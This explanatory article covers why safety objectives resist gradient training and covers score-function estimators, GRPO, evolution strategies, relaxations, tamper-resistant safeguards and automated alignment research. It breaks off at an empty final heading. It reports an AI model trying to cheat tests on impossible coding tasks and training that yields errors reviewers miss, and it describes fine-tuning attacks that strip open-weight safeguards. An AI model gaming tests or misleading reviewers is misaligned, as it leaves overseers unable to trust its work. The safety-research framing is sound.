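# Non-differentiable and hard-to-optimise objectives in training AI systems for safety

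## How gradient training works and what can block it

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure is designed to minimise or maximise. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, learn by gradient methods, which calculate how very small changes to the network would affect the objective and then change the network in the direction that improves it. Many properties that people want in a safe AI system don't suit these methods. For example, a reviewer marks an answer as harmful or harmless, or a system either stays within a spending limit or exceeds it, and a slightly different network usually gets the same result.

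Strictly speaking, a function is non-differentiable only at points where its slope does not exist. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for scores whose slope is zero almost everywhere. An objective with neither problem can still be hard to optimise.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which the literature writes together as θ. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Its gradient, written ∇L(θ), is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope, and repeats:

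θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the aim is to raise a number rather than lower it, the minus sign becomes a plus and the procedure is called gradient ascent. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using all the data but makes the gradient somewhat noisier.

Each step of gradient training depends only on the slope of the objective at the current parameters. If the objective is flat between those parameters and a much better setting nearby, the better setting has no effect on the step.

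### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, and goes on. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product, in the notation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026):

π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) · π(y₁ | x, y₀) · π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) · …

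An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The softmax function smoothly turns the network's raw outputs into token probabilities, so a tiny change in θ makes a tiny change in the probability of every answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts an existing model to make example answers more probable. The loss for one example is −ln π(y | x), which is 1.71 for the answer above and would fall to 1.02 if its probability doubled. This loss has a usable slope everywhere, but suitable examples can be hard to get. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that good reference answers are expensive, and that some aims, such as making a model less toxic or less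 biased, are difficult to express as reference answers.

### Reinforcement learning

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and reinforcement learning needs only the judgement. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many published variants for language models to one loop. The model generates several answers to each prompt, an outside source labels them good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the labelled answers. The outside source, called the judge, may be a person, a program or another model. The number it assigns to an answer is the reward.

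The last step of the loop looks much like supervised fine-tuning. For M sampled answers y₁ to y_M, the update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where Zᵢ is a weight that depends on the rewards. In REINFORCE, the oldest version, Zᵢ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, so the model simply trains on those of its own answers that passed.

A network learns much more from each example in supervised training than in reinforcement learning. Grosse and Ba's lecture slides, *Policy Gradient*, compare the two methods on recognising handwritten digits. The supervised update uses the correct digit for every image. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network guesses a digit and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. An untrained network guesses right about one time in ten, so about nine images in ten leave it unchanged, and Grosse and Ba remark that nobody would train a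 digit classifier this way. They also note that the reinforcement-learning update treats an answer as a whole. If a long answer earns the reward, all of its steps become more probable, including the poor ones.

### A score with no slope

A simple example is a system with a single parameter w that receives one dangerous request. It refuses if w is above 0 and complies otherwise. A judge gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance.

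When w is −2, the score is 0. The score is still 0 at −1.99, so the slope is 0, each update adds 0, and w never changes during training. The same holds at −5 and at −0.01. At w = 0 the score jumps by 1. Measured across the jump, the slope is 100 for a step of 0.01 and 10,000 for a step of 0.0001. It grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the slope at w = 0 is undefined. In *Training a Classifier*, Grosse makes the same argument for a classifier scored by its number of mistakes and concludes that "Gradient descent will go nowhere."

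Now suppose the system chooses at random, refusing with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The same judge still scores each answer 0 or 1, but the average score over many answers equals the probability of refusal, which rises smoothly with w.

| w | Score, fixed rule | Slope | Average score, random choice | Slope | Slope of the log-probability in SFT on a written refusal |
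|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | jumps | none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |

Language models sample their answers at random, which smooths the average reward even when the scoring rule is jagged. The average reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. The rewards are fixed numbers, and only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters θ. With a yes/no reward, this average is the probability of a good answer, as Davis and Recht write it. Score-function estimators recover its gradient from sampled answers and their rewards, without differentiating the scoring rule. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), the reward need not be continuous, but the drawback of using it this way is variance. Outside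 language modelling, *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) gives conditions under which adding random noise to a jagged function's input and averaging the outputs yields a differentiable function.

Only the average is smooth, though, and a deployed system may not behave like its average. At w = −0.1, the random system refuses 47.5% of the time, while a version that always gave its most likely answer would never refuse.

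### Three difficulties

It follows that "this objective cannot be trained by gradient" can mean three quite different things.

1. Missing slope: the score has no useful derivative, as with the fixed rule above.
2. Weak signal: an estimate of the gradient exists, but it is close to zero or noise drowns it.
3. Mismatched substitute: the gradient is perfectly usable but belongs to some other quantity, which departs from the target objective, the safety property that people actually want.

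Averaging over sampled answers often gets round the missing slope, but it doesn't by itself fix a weak signal. In the table, the random system at w = −5 has a slope of 0.007, so training would make progress, but extremely slowly. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that when nearly all of a language model's answers to a prompt earn about the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, however poor the reward is. This applies to a model that complies with a dangerous request almost every time.

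Noise adds to the problem, because training has to estimate the average from sampled answers. At w = −5, about one answer in 150 is a refusal. Under the simplest update, the other 149 contribute nothing and the single refusal contributes a push of 0.993. About 95% of the time, a batch of eight answers contains no refusal. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same pattern for yes/no rewards in general, with no learning signal from most samples and "an outsized jump" from the rest. Larger batches reduce the noise but require more computing, and they don't increase the true slope.

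The older way to handle a missing gradient is to train on a substitute objective, which introduces the third difficulty. Grosse's *Learning a Classifier* uses the standard name, surrogate loss, for a loss that replaces the one people care about because it is easier to optimise. His notes in *Training a Classifier* show how this can go wrong. Suppose a classifier outputs a number y, where the correct value is 1 and anything above one half counts as "yes", and the loss is half the squared distance from 1. An output of 0 is a mistake and has a loss of 0.5. An output of 9 is a correct and very confident "yes", but has a loss of 32. Training will therefore push the 9 down strongly, and may misclassify other examples as a result. The gradients are accurate throughout, but they are gradients of squared distance, and the aim was to reduce the number of mistakes.

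The average reward can also be a mismatched substitute for the intended goal. If a system must never give out a certain piece of information, an average reward of 0.999 still allows one failure in a thousand answers.

### What "unlearnable" means

A failed training run is evidence only that an objective is unlearnable with a particular model, data, method and budget, meaning that training under those conditions fails to improve it. Engineers sometimes call an objective unlearnable after such a run as if this were true under all conditions.

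The clearest case for including the method comes from controlled experiments by Razin and colleagues. They first trained three small networks on three classification datasets (two of images, one of sentence pairs) to spread probability over several labels per example. They then fine-tuned each network towards a single label per example, which for some examples was not one of the earlier labels. With so few labels, they could compute the exact gradient of the average reward, which removed sampling noise. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the examples whose target was not an earlier label. Supervised fine-tuning of the same networks on the same examples quickly reached the maximum. The last column of the table shows why: at w = −5, a written refusal gives a slope about 150 times that of the average score. These were not safety tasks, so the result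 applies to refusals or confidence statements only to the extent that the same mechanism operates there.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes a related case. Gradients vanish in networks whose units have flat regions in their response. A different update rule that still uses only local information solved the learning problem efficiently.

The length of a training run matters because, in a short run, an objective that the model learns slowly looks the same as one it can't learn at all. In a simplified setting with linear models, Razin and colleagues showed that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the starting model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning needs time that grows no faster than ln(1/s). Ignoring constants, when s = 0.01 the bound is 10,000 for reinforcement learning and less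 than 5 for supervised fine-tuning.

Davis and Recht state that if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, fine-tuning on correct answers makes no progress, however the algorithm is refined. A stronger model that sometimes succeeds, or a person who writes a few good answers, removes this obstacle.

Even the theoretical results are less absolute than they may sound. One standard hard problem, parity, is to decide whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The 2017 paper showed that the gradient is practically the same whichever positions are chosen, so it gives almost no information about them. Yet *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) expresses the belief that gradient descent could learn parity in feasible time from a carefully chosen starting point.

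Failing to optimise an objective also differs from specifying it badly, where the written objective would be wrong even if training achieved it completely. *Alignment* (2025), a set of slides from a university course on trustworthy AI, lists among its ideas for rewards one that goes up when a model uses words like "great" or "thanks" and down when it uses words like "evil" and "hate". A model could easily learn this reward and still give dangerous instructions in polite language. The training curve would look excellent, but more samples, a better estimator or a larger budget would only make the model more polite, and the remedy is to rewrite the reward. When the reward does describe the wanted behaviour and the curve stays flat, describing that behaviour more exactly may achieve nothing, because the model still never produces an answer that earns the reward.

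## Which safety objectives resist gradient training, and why

A missing gradient, a weak training signal and a proxy that doesn't match the objective require different remedies, so engineers need to know which problem they have before they start a training run. Asking the following five questions in order will usually identify it.

1. Can anyone measure it? There must be some way of examining the model or its answers that reliably tells better from worse. If there is none, the other questions are idle, because training has no correct score to raise.
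2. Is the measurement a number or a verdict? A verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless" has no usable slope.
3. What does it cover? A property can belong to one answer, to several answers together, to every prompt that somebody might write, or to what the model becomes after other people have changed it. Wider coverage makes each measurement more expensive.
4. How often does the present model satisfy it? The success rate is the share of sampled answers to a prompt that earn the reward. Near 0 or near 1, the signal is weak.
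5. Is the average what matters? If one failure is unacceptable, the average reward is a mismatched substitute.

The fourth answer depends on the model as much as on the objective, and it changes during training, so the table gives only typical answers for it.

| Objective | Measurement | Covers | Present success | Average enough? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Judge's verdict or score | One answer | From almost never to almost always | For a first approximation | No slope; weak signal at either extreme |
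| Human preference | Verdict on a pair | Two answers | Half, between a model's own answers | Usually | No slope; human verdicts are slow and costly |
| Calibrated confidence | Stated confidence against share correct | Many answers | Partial | Yes, over many questions | One answer cannot show it |
| Report that agrees with the model's other answers | Verdict on the match | Separate answers | Sometimes near chance | Usually | No gradient path between the answers |
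| Limit on violations | Count or total | All answers in a period | Varies | No | The average can improve while the model breaks the limit |
| Rare severe failures | Verdict and severity | The worst few cases | Nearly always | No | Samples contain few failures or none |
| Robustness to every wording | Verdict on the worst wording | All prompts with one meaning | High on common wordings, otherwise unknown | No | Nobody can try every wording |
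| General ability retained | Test scores | Many tasks | Full at the start | Usually | No slope; tests cost too much to run at every step |
| Resistance to later fine-tuning | Harm score after fine-tuning | The model's future versions | Low | No | The gradient runs through another training run |
| Sound research judgements | None that is reliable | Whole bodies of evidence | Unknown | No | No correct score exists |

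### From single answers to worst cases

Refusal is the objective that resists gradient training least, but it is harder to measure than it looks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, uses an automatic judge called StrongREJECT. It gives each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how far the answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. This score can't be differentiated with respect to the model's weights, because the judge scores finished text, but sampling many answers gets around this. The choice of judge is a harder problem. When fine-tuning raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other harm tests tended to rise too, but with correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71. A low score also doesn't always mean the model refused. The base version of one model, Mistral-7B, scored 0.31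 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64, probably because the base version was bad at following instructions.

When human preference is the objective, people compare two answers at a time. If both come from the same model, each wins half the time on average, so a lack of successes is rarely a problem. But people cannot judge every answer generated during training, so engineers usually train on a model's predictions of which answer people would choose.

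Measuring calibration takes even more answers, because a model that says it is 70% sure should be right about 70% of the times it says so, and a single answer is either right or wrong. However, some scoring rules reward honest confidence one answer at a time.

A related objective is for a model to report truthfully what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, separately, whether it knew the answer. For Gemma3 4B, a small open model, the claim matched whether the model answered correctly in 52.75% of cases. Park and colleagues write that backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradient, cannot work across separate runs of the model. Estimators that need only sampled answers and a joint reward do not need to backpropagate across runs. A model can also get a high average match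 by answering most questions correctly and claiming to know nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash matched in 90.71% of cases, but it answered 92.68% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96.34% of them, so claiming to know every answer would have scored slightly higher. On a measure that discounts this habit, it came last of three commercial models.

Limits, rare failures and unusual wordings are hard to train for because gradient training usually optimises an average. A purchasing agent with a limit of 100 euros per order may spend 60 on average and still place some orders for 300. If a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 contains none about 90% of the time, and training on that sample then has no failure to correct. Robustness to every wording depends on the worst case, but nobody can list every wording, so a search finds only the worst one it tries. Special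 training methods for all three problems replace the plain average with constraints or deliberately difficult cases.

The aim of retaining ability is for a model to keep the general abilities it had before safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define lost ability as the drop in a general test score after safety training. They note that such scores are often non-differentiable or take too much computation to calculate during training, so they use ordinary training losses on small sets of general examples as surrogates.

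### Safeguards that must survive later fine-tuning

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and continue training them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to give harmful answers. The developer therefore wants to release parameters θ₀ that stay safe after others train them further.

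Suppose that person takes k steps of gradient descent on a loss ℓ of their own:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(θ₀), θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇ℓ(θ₁), … up to θₖ

The developer's safety loss L applies to θₖ, but the developer controls only θ₀. By the chain rule, the gradient that the developer needs is

∇L(θₖ) with respect to θ₀ = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηHₖ₋₁) · ∇L(θₖ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at θᵢ, which describes how the slopes of ℓ change as the parameters move. Each step of the later training adds a factor, and an exact calculation has to store or recompute every intermediate model and work back through all of them. *INFUSER* (2026), which concerns training data for reasoning models, calls exact differentiation of this kind "prohibitively expensive" for reinforcement-learning updates of large language models. Even an exact result would hold only for one fine-tuning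 run, and other people may choose different data, learning rates and run lengths.

The exact gradient takes a lot of compute, and it can also be tiny. In a model with one parameter, if ηH is 0.1 at every step, each factor 1 − ηH is 0.9, and the product after 64 steps is about 0.001. Only about a thousandth of any change the developer made to θ₀ then remains. This explains why later training so easily undoes earlier training, although curvature varies within real networks, which gives defenders some chance of making changes that last.

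The standard shortcut is to replace all the factors by 1. It comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) found that dropping the second derivatives made almost no difference to performance on an image-classification benchmark and sped up computation by about a third. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that the shortcut adds an error to the gradient, and that this error is harmless only under certain conditions. In the one-parameter example, the shortcut gives a slope about 850 times too large. With many parameters, the omitted factors would shrink the gradient more in some directions than in others, so the shortcut's gradient can also point the wrong way.

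In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used this technique for the opposite purpose, to make a model hard to retrain. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. Each round simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, computes the gradient of a safety loss at the attacked parameters, and applies that gradient to the original parameters as if the 64 steps had not happened. A second loss preserves general ability. They ran 750 rounds for the hazardous-knowledge safeguard.

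The safety loss had to be chosen carefully. When it was simply the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded. A loss that rewards maximum uncertainty about the next token held throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, while accuracy recovered to between 61.3% and 66.0% with four other defences. Across the three subject areas they tested, TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR improved refusal much less. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time according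 to the paper's results table (61.7% in its text), compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. TAR was also less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that its simulated attacks had not included.

Independent tests have been less favourable to TAR. Hossain and colleagues searched for the strongest settings of nine attacks on each of 21 models, allowing an attack to lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The published TAR model did better than the same model without TAR by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two. All these tests concerned refusal, where TAR's original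 gain was already modest, so they are weaker evidence against its results on hazardous knowledge.

Casper and colleagues, in a review of both kinds of safeguard first circulated in 2025, found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds some theoretical reason for caution. It proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of methods that slow later training, though this requires a linear increase in model size.

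It isn't clear how much the approximate gradient contributes to this disappointing record. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and an exact gradient for the wrong attacks would not help. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, but acknowledge that safeguards added after the main training may be fundamentally limited.

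Another approach avoids the nested calculation by removing hazardous material from the data before the main training begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to tampering than safeguards added afterwards did. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation, reporting that an unfiltered model can easily gain the same apparent resistance through a change in how the parameters represent the model. This suggests that the missing knowledge may contribute little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the effectiveness of open-weight safeguards against real attacks as uncertain. For now, a developer who releases a model's parameters should expect that a determined person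 can remove its safeguards.

### Research judgements that people cannot reliably check

Resistance to fine-tuning is hard to optimise, but testers can attack a model and measure what happens. Some other objectives are hard even to measure. The main example comes from plans to let AI systems do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. They take the end product of such research to be an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden aim.

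Nobody can check that estimate directly, because this would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a network's internal workings, and then have to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps average out random mistakes, but not errors that the reviewers share.

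Training on reviewers' approval rewards work that looks right to them. For example, if 70 of 100 research reports are correct, 20 contain errors that reviewers notice and 10 contain errors that they miss, reviewers approve 80. If training then turns half of the 20 noticeably wrong reports into correct ones and the other half into reports with errors that reviewers miss, approval rises to 100 and the number of correct reports rises to 80, but the number of wrong reports that reviewers approve doubles from 10 to 20. The approval figures would be the same if training had corrected every report.

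Combining correct reports can also lead to errors. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading, and the chances are independent, all ten will mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may all mislead in one case out of five. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to share more of these hidden assumptions than human research, because copies of a model have the same parameters and training data. They also expect unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, too much material for reviewers to read closely and, eventually, arguments that people cannot follow.

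One reply is that human science is also full of errors and has corrected them by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for fields where a failed attempt is safe, but in AI research the first visible sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use. However, their paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and nobody has measured how many more errors would escape notice in AI research. Most of the current misbehaviour it cites, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, is of a kind that people can still catch fairly easily.

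The first of two proposed approaches is to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. A system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. The objection is that this training is no better than the existing tests, and nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task. Good performance on other tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, is weak evidence that it will, because people can tell good writing from bad and so provide a reliable training signal. A well-tested theory of how skills carry over would answer the objection, but researchers do not have one yet.

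The second route is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until they narrow the dispute to one point that a person can decide. Some of the smaller questions this produces will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Existing methods also assume that the partial answers combine in a simple way, but the evidence in a safety assessment is uncertain and interdependent. Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking up a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for safety research is an open question.

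Changing the optimiser does not remove this obstacle, because any optimiser, with or without gradients, would only raise reviewers' approval. A more powerful one may make the problem worse by finding more of the errors that reviewers miss. Progress has to come from better measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues propose starting with tasks whose answers can be checked. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can check, or AI systems could attempt research problems that people solved after the systems' training cutoff. Researchers could then count how often reviewers approve wrong answers.

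## Estimating a gradient when the score has none

Even a trustworthy judge may return only a score for each answer, with no gradient to show which way training should move the model's weights. Developers can estimate that direction by varying the model's answers, varying its weights, or replacing a discrete choice inside the model with a smooth one.

### The score-function estimator

As before, the average reward for a prompt x is

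J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(y)

where r(y) is the reward of answer y. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can list every answer, so the sum has to become an average over answers that the model actually generates. A rule about logarithms makes this possible. The slope of log π is ∇π divided by π, so ∇π = π · ∇log π, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) = average of [ r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

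In practice the trainer samples some answers, multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Backpropagation gives its gradient without passing through the judge, so the judge only has to return a number.

The earlier refusal example confirms the formula. At w = −2, the system refuses with probability 0.119. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to w is 0.881 for refusing and −0.119 for complying. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the formula gives 0.119 × 0.881 × 1 + 0.881 × (−0.119) × 0 = 0.105, which matches the slope of the average score in the earlier table.

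The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, but any one estimate may be far off. The standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a fixed number b, the baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the term containing b averages to b × 0 = 0.

Suppose a judge gives 11 for a refusal and 10 for compliance, and w = 0. Without a baseline, a refusal pushes w up by 5.5 and compliance pushes it down by 5. The average push is the correct 0.25, but a trainer would need thousands of samples to distinguish it from noise. With a baseline of b = 10.5, every answer pushes w up by exactly 0.25.

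The average reward is a convenient baseline, but not always the best one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and w = 2, the system already refuses 88% of the time, and subtracting the average raises the standard deviation of a single estimate from 0.04 to 0.25.

### GRPO

GRPO takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer gets an advantage, which Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compute as

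Aₖ = (rₖ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + 0.0001)

If two answers out of eight get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two good answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is 0.

The full loss adds two restraints:

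L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ [ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) − 0.04 κ ]

The sum runs over all M tokens in the batch. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further based on one batch. The penalty κ is e^δ − δ − 1, where δ is the token's log-probability under the starting model minus its current log-probability. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

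If the trainer takes only one step per batch, as Latif and colleagues did, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is then A · ∇log π with a penalty for drifting, so GRPO is essentially the score-function estimator with a group baseline and a rescaled reward.

The rescaling changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that, with yes/no rewards and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation turns the slope of the success rate p into the slope of 2 · arcsin(√p). Prompts with very low or very high success rates then count for more. For the refusal system at w = −5, the slope grows from 0.007 to about 0.08. But the noise grows by the same factor, and most groups of eight still contain no refusal.

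### Evolution strategies and other zeroth-order methods

Zeroth-order methods use only values of the objective, whereas first-order methods use its gradient. Evolution strategies (ES) belong to the zeroth-order family. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, repeat four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different set of random numbers to the weights of each: copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where every entry of εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
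2. Let each copy answer a set of prompts and record its average reward fᵢ.
3. Subtract the mean of the 30 rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation, which gives zᵢ.
4. Move the original weights towards the copies that did well: θ ← θ + α · (1/30) · Σ zᵢεᵢ.

The mathematics is the same as before, with random weights in place of random answers. Let J_σ(θ) be the average score of all the noisy copies around θ. Its gradient is

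∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · average of [ J(θ + σε) · ε ]

The factor ε/σ is the slope of the log-probability of drawing those particular weights. The method works even if J has jumps, because adding noise and averaging smooths them out. Standardising the rewards in step 3 makes the result a slightly biased estimate of the direction, with a scale that no longer depends on the size of the rewards.

How much this smoothing helps depends on the width of the noise. Suppose the reward is 0 when w is below 0 and 1 when it is above, and w starts at −1. With noise of width s, the average reward of the copies is the share that lands above 0, and the slope of that average at w = −1 is e^(−1/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)).

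| Noise width s | Share of copies above 0 | Smoothed slope at w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 46.0% | 0.04 |

At s = 0.1 the slope is nonzero in theory, but in practice no copy will ever cross the threshold. At s = 0.5, about half of all populations of 30 copies contain none that cross it. The slope is largest when s, the width of the noise, equals the distance to the threshold, which nobody knows beforehand in a real model.

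Wider noise has a drawback, because the smoothed score is an average over many perturbed models and the developer releases only one. Suppose the reward is 1 within a narrow range of parameter values, 0.1 wide, and 0.5 across a broad plateau elsewhere. With noise of width 1, the average score is about 0.04 around the narrow peak and 0.5 on the plateau, so ES moves to the plateau. This is a worse result if the peak was the wanted behaviour, but it can be a better one if the peak came from gaming the score or if the model must keep working after small changes to its weights.

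Another common zeroth-order method tries one random direction v in both senses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, write the estimate for a loss f as

[ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / (2β) · v

The difference measures how steeply the loss rises along v, and multiplying by v turns that number into a direction. Any constant part of the loss cancels, much as it does when a baseline is subtracted.

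Noise is the main weakness of both methods in large models. In a space of three billion weights, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the objective is smooth and the noise is independent in every weight, an update built from 30 such directions has a cosine of about √(30 / 3,000,000,000), or 0.0001, with the true gradient (1 would be perfect agreement). Nearly all of each step is therefore random movement. Liu and colleagues' convergence bound reflects this, since beyond a certain point the step size it permits shrinks in proportion to the number of weights.

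In exchange, training needs little more memory than running the model. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each noisy copy of the model, add the noise one layer at a time, and subtract it after the test. Each copy always chooses the most likely next token, so the training score measures the single answer this produces. The score-function estimator needs randomly sampled answers and optimises their average score.

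### Relaxing a discrete choice

A relaxation replaces the jump with a smooth approximation so that ordinary backpropagation can be used. In language models, the jump comes from choosing one token. The Gumbel-softmax method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability. Picking the token with the highest total would give an exact sample from the model. The method instead divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax, which gives a blend such as 90% of one token and 10% of another. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, but a real answer never contains blended tokens, so the gradient is biased. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a real choice but makes the gradient noisier.

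The straight-through method uses the actual discrete choice in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the choice were smooth. The resulting gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a switch b is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the loss is (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for b = 0 and 0.3025 for b = 1, so the expected loss has a slope of +0.1 with respect to p, and training should lower p. The straight-through slope is 2(b − 0.45), which averages −0.7 at p = 0.1, so training raises p until it reaches 0.45.

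Relaxations also need a differentiable path from the choice to the final score. This path can exist when the scorer is a neural network that accepts blended tokens, but not when it is a person or an ordinary program. None of the language-model experiments below uses a relaxation.

| | Score-function estimators, including GRPO | ES and two-point zeroth-order methods | Relaxations |
|---|---|---|---|
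| Bias | None for the plain average reward; GRPO's rescaling changes the objective | Optimise a smoothed version of the score | Gradient of a softened or mismatched function |
| Noise | High when success is rare or answers are long | High when the model has many weights | Lower, but rises as the temperature falls |
| Memory | Gradients and optimiser data; often a second copy of the model | Little more than running the model | Backpropagation through model and judge |
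| Samples | Several answers per prompt | Many tests of altered models | Often few |
| Objectives accepted | Any score of sampled answers | Any score of a whole model | Only those with a differentiable path to the score |

### Evidence on arithmetic and answer length

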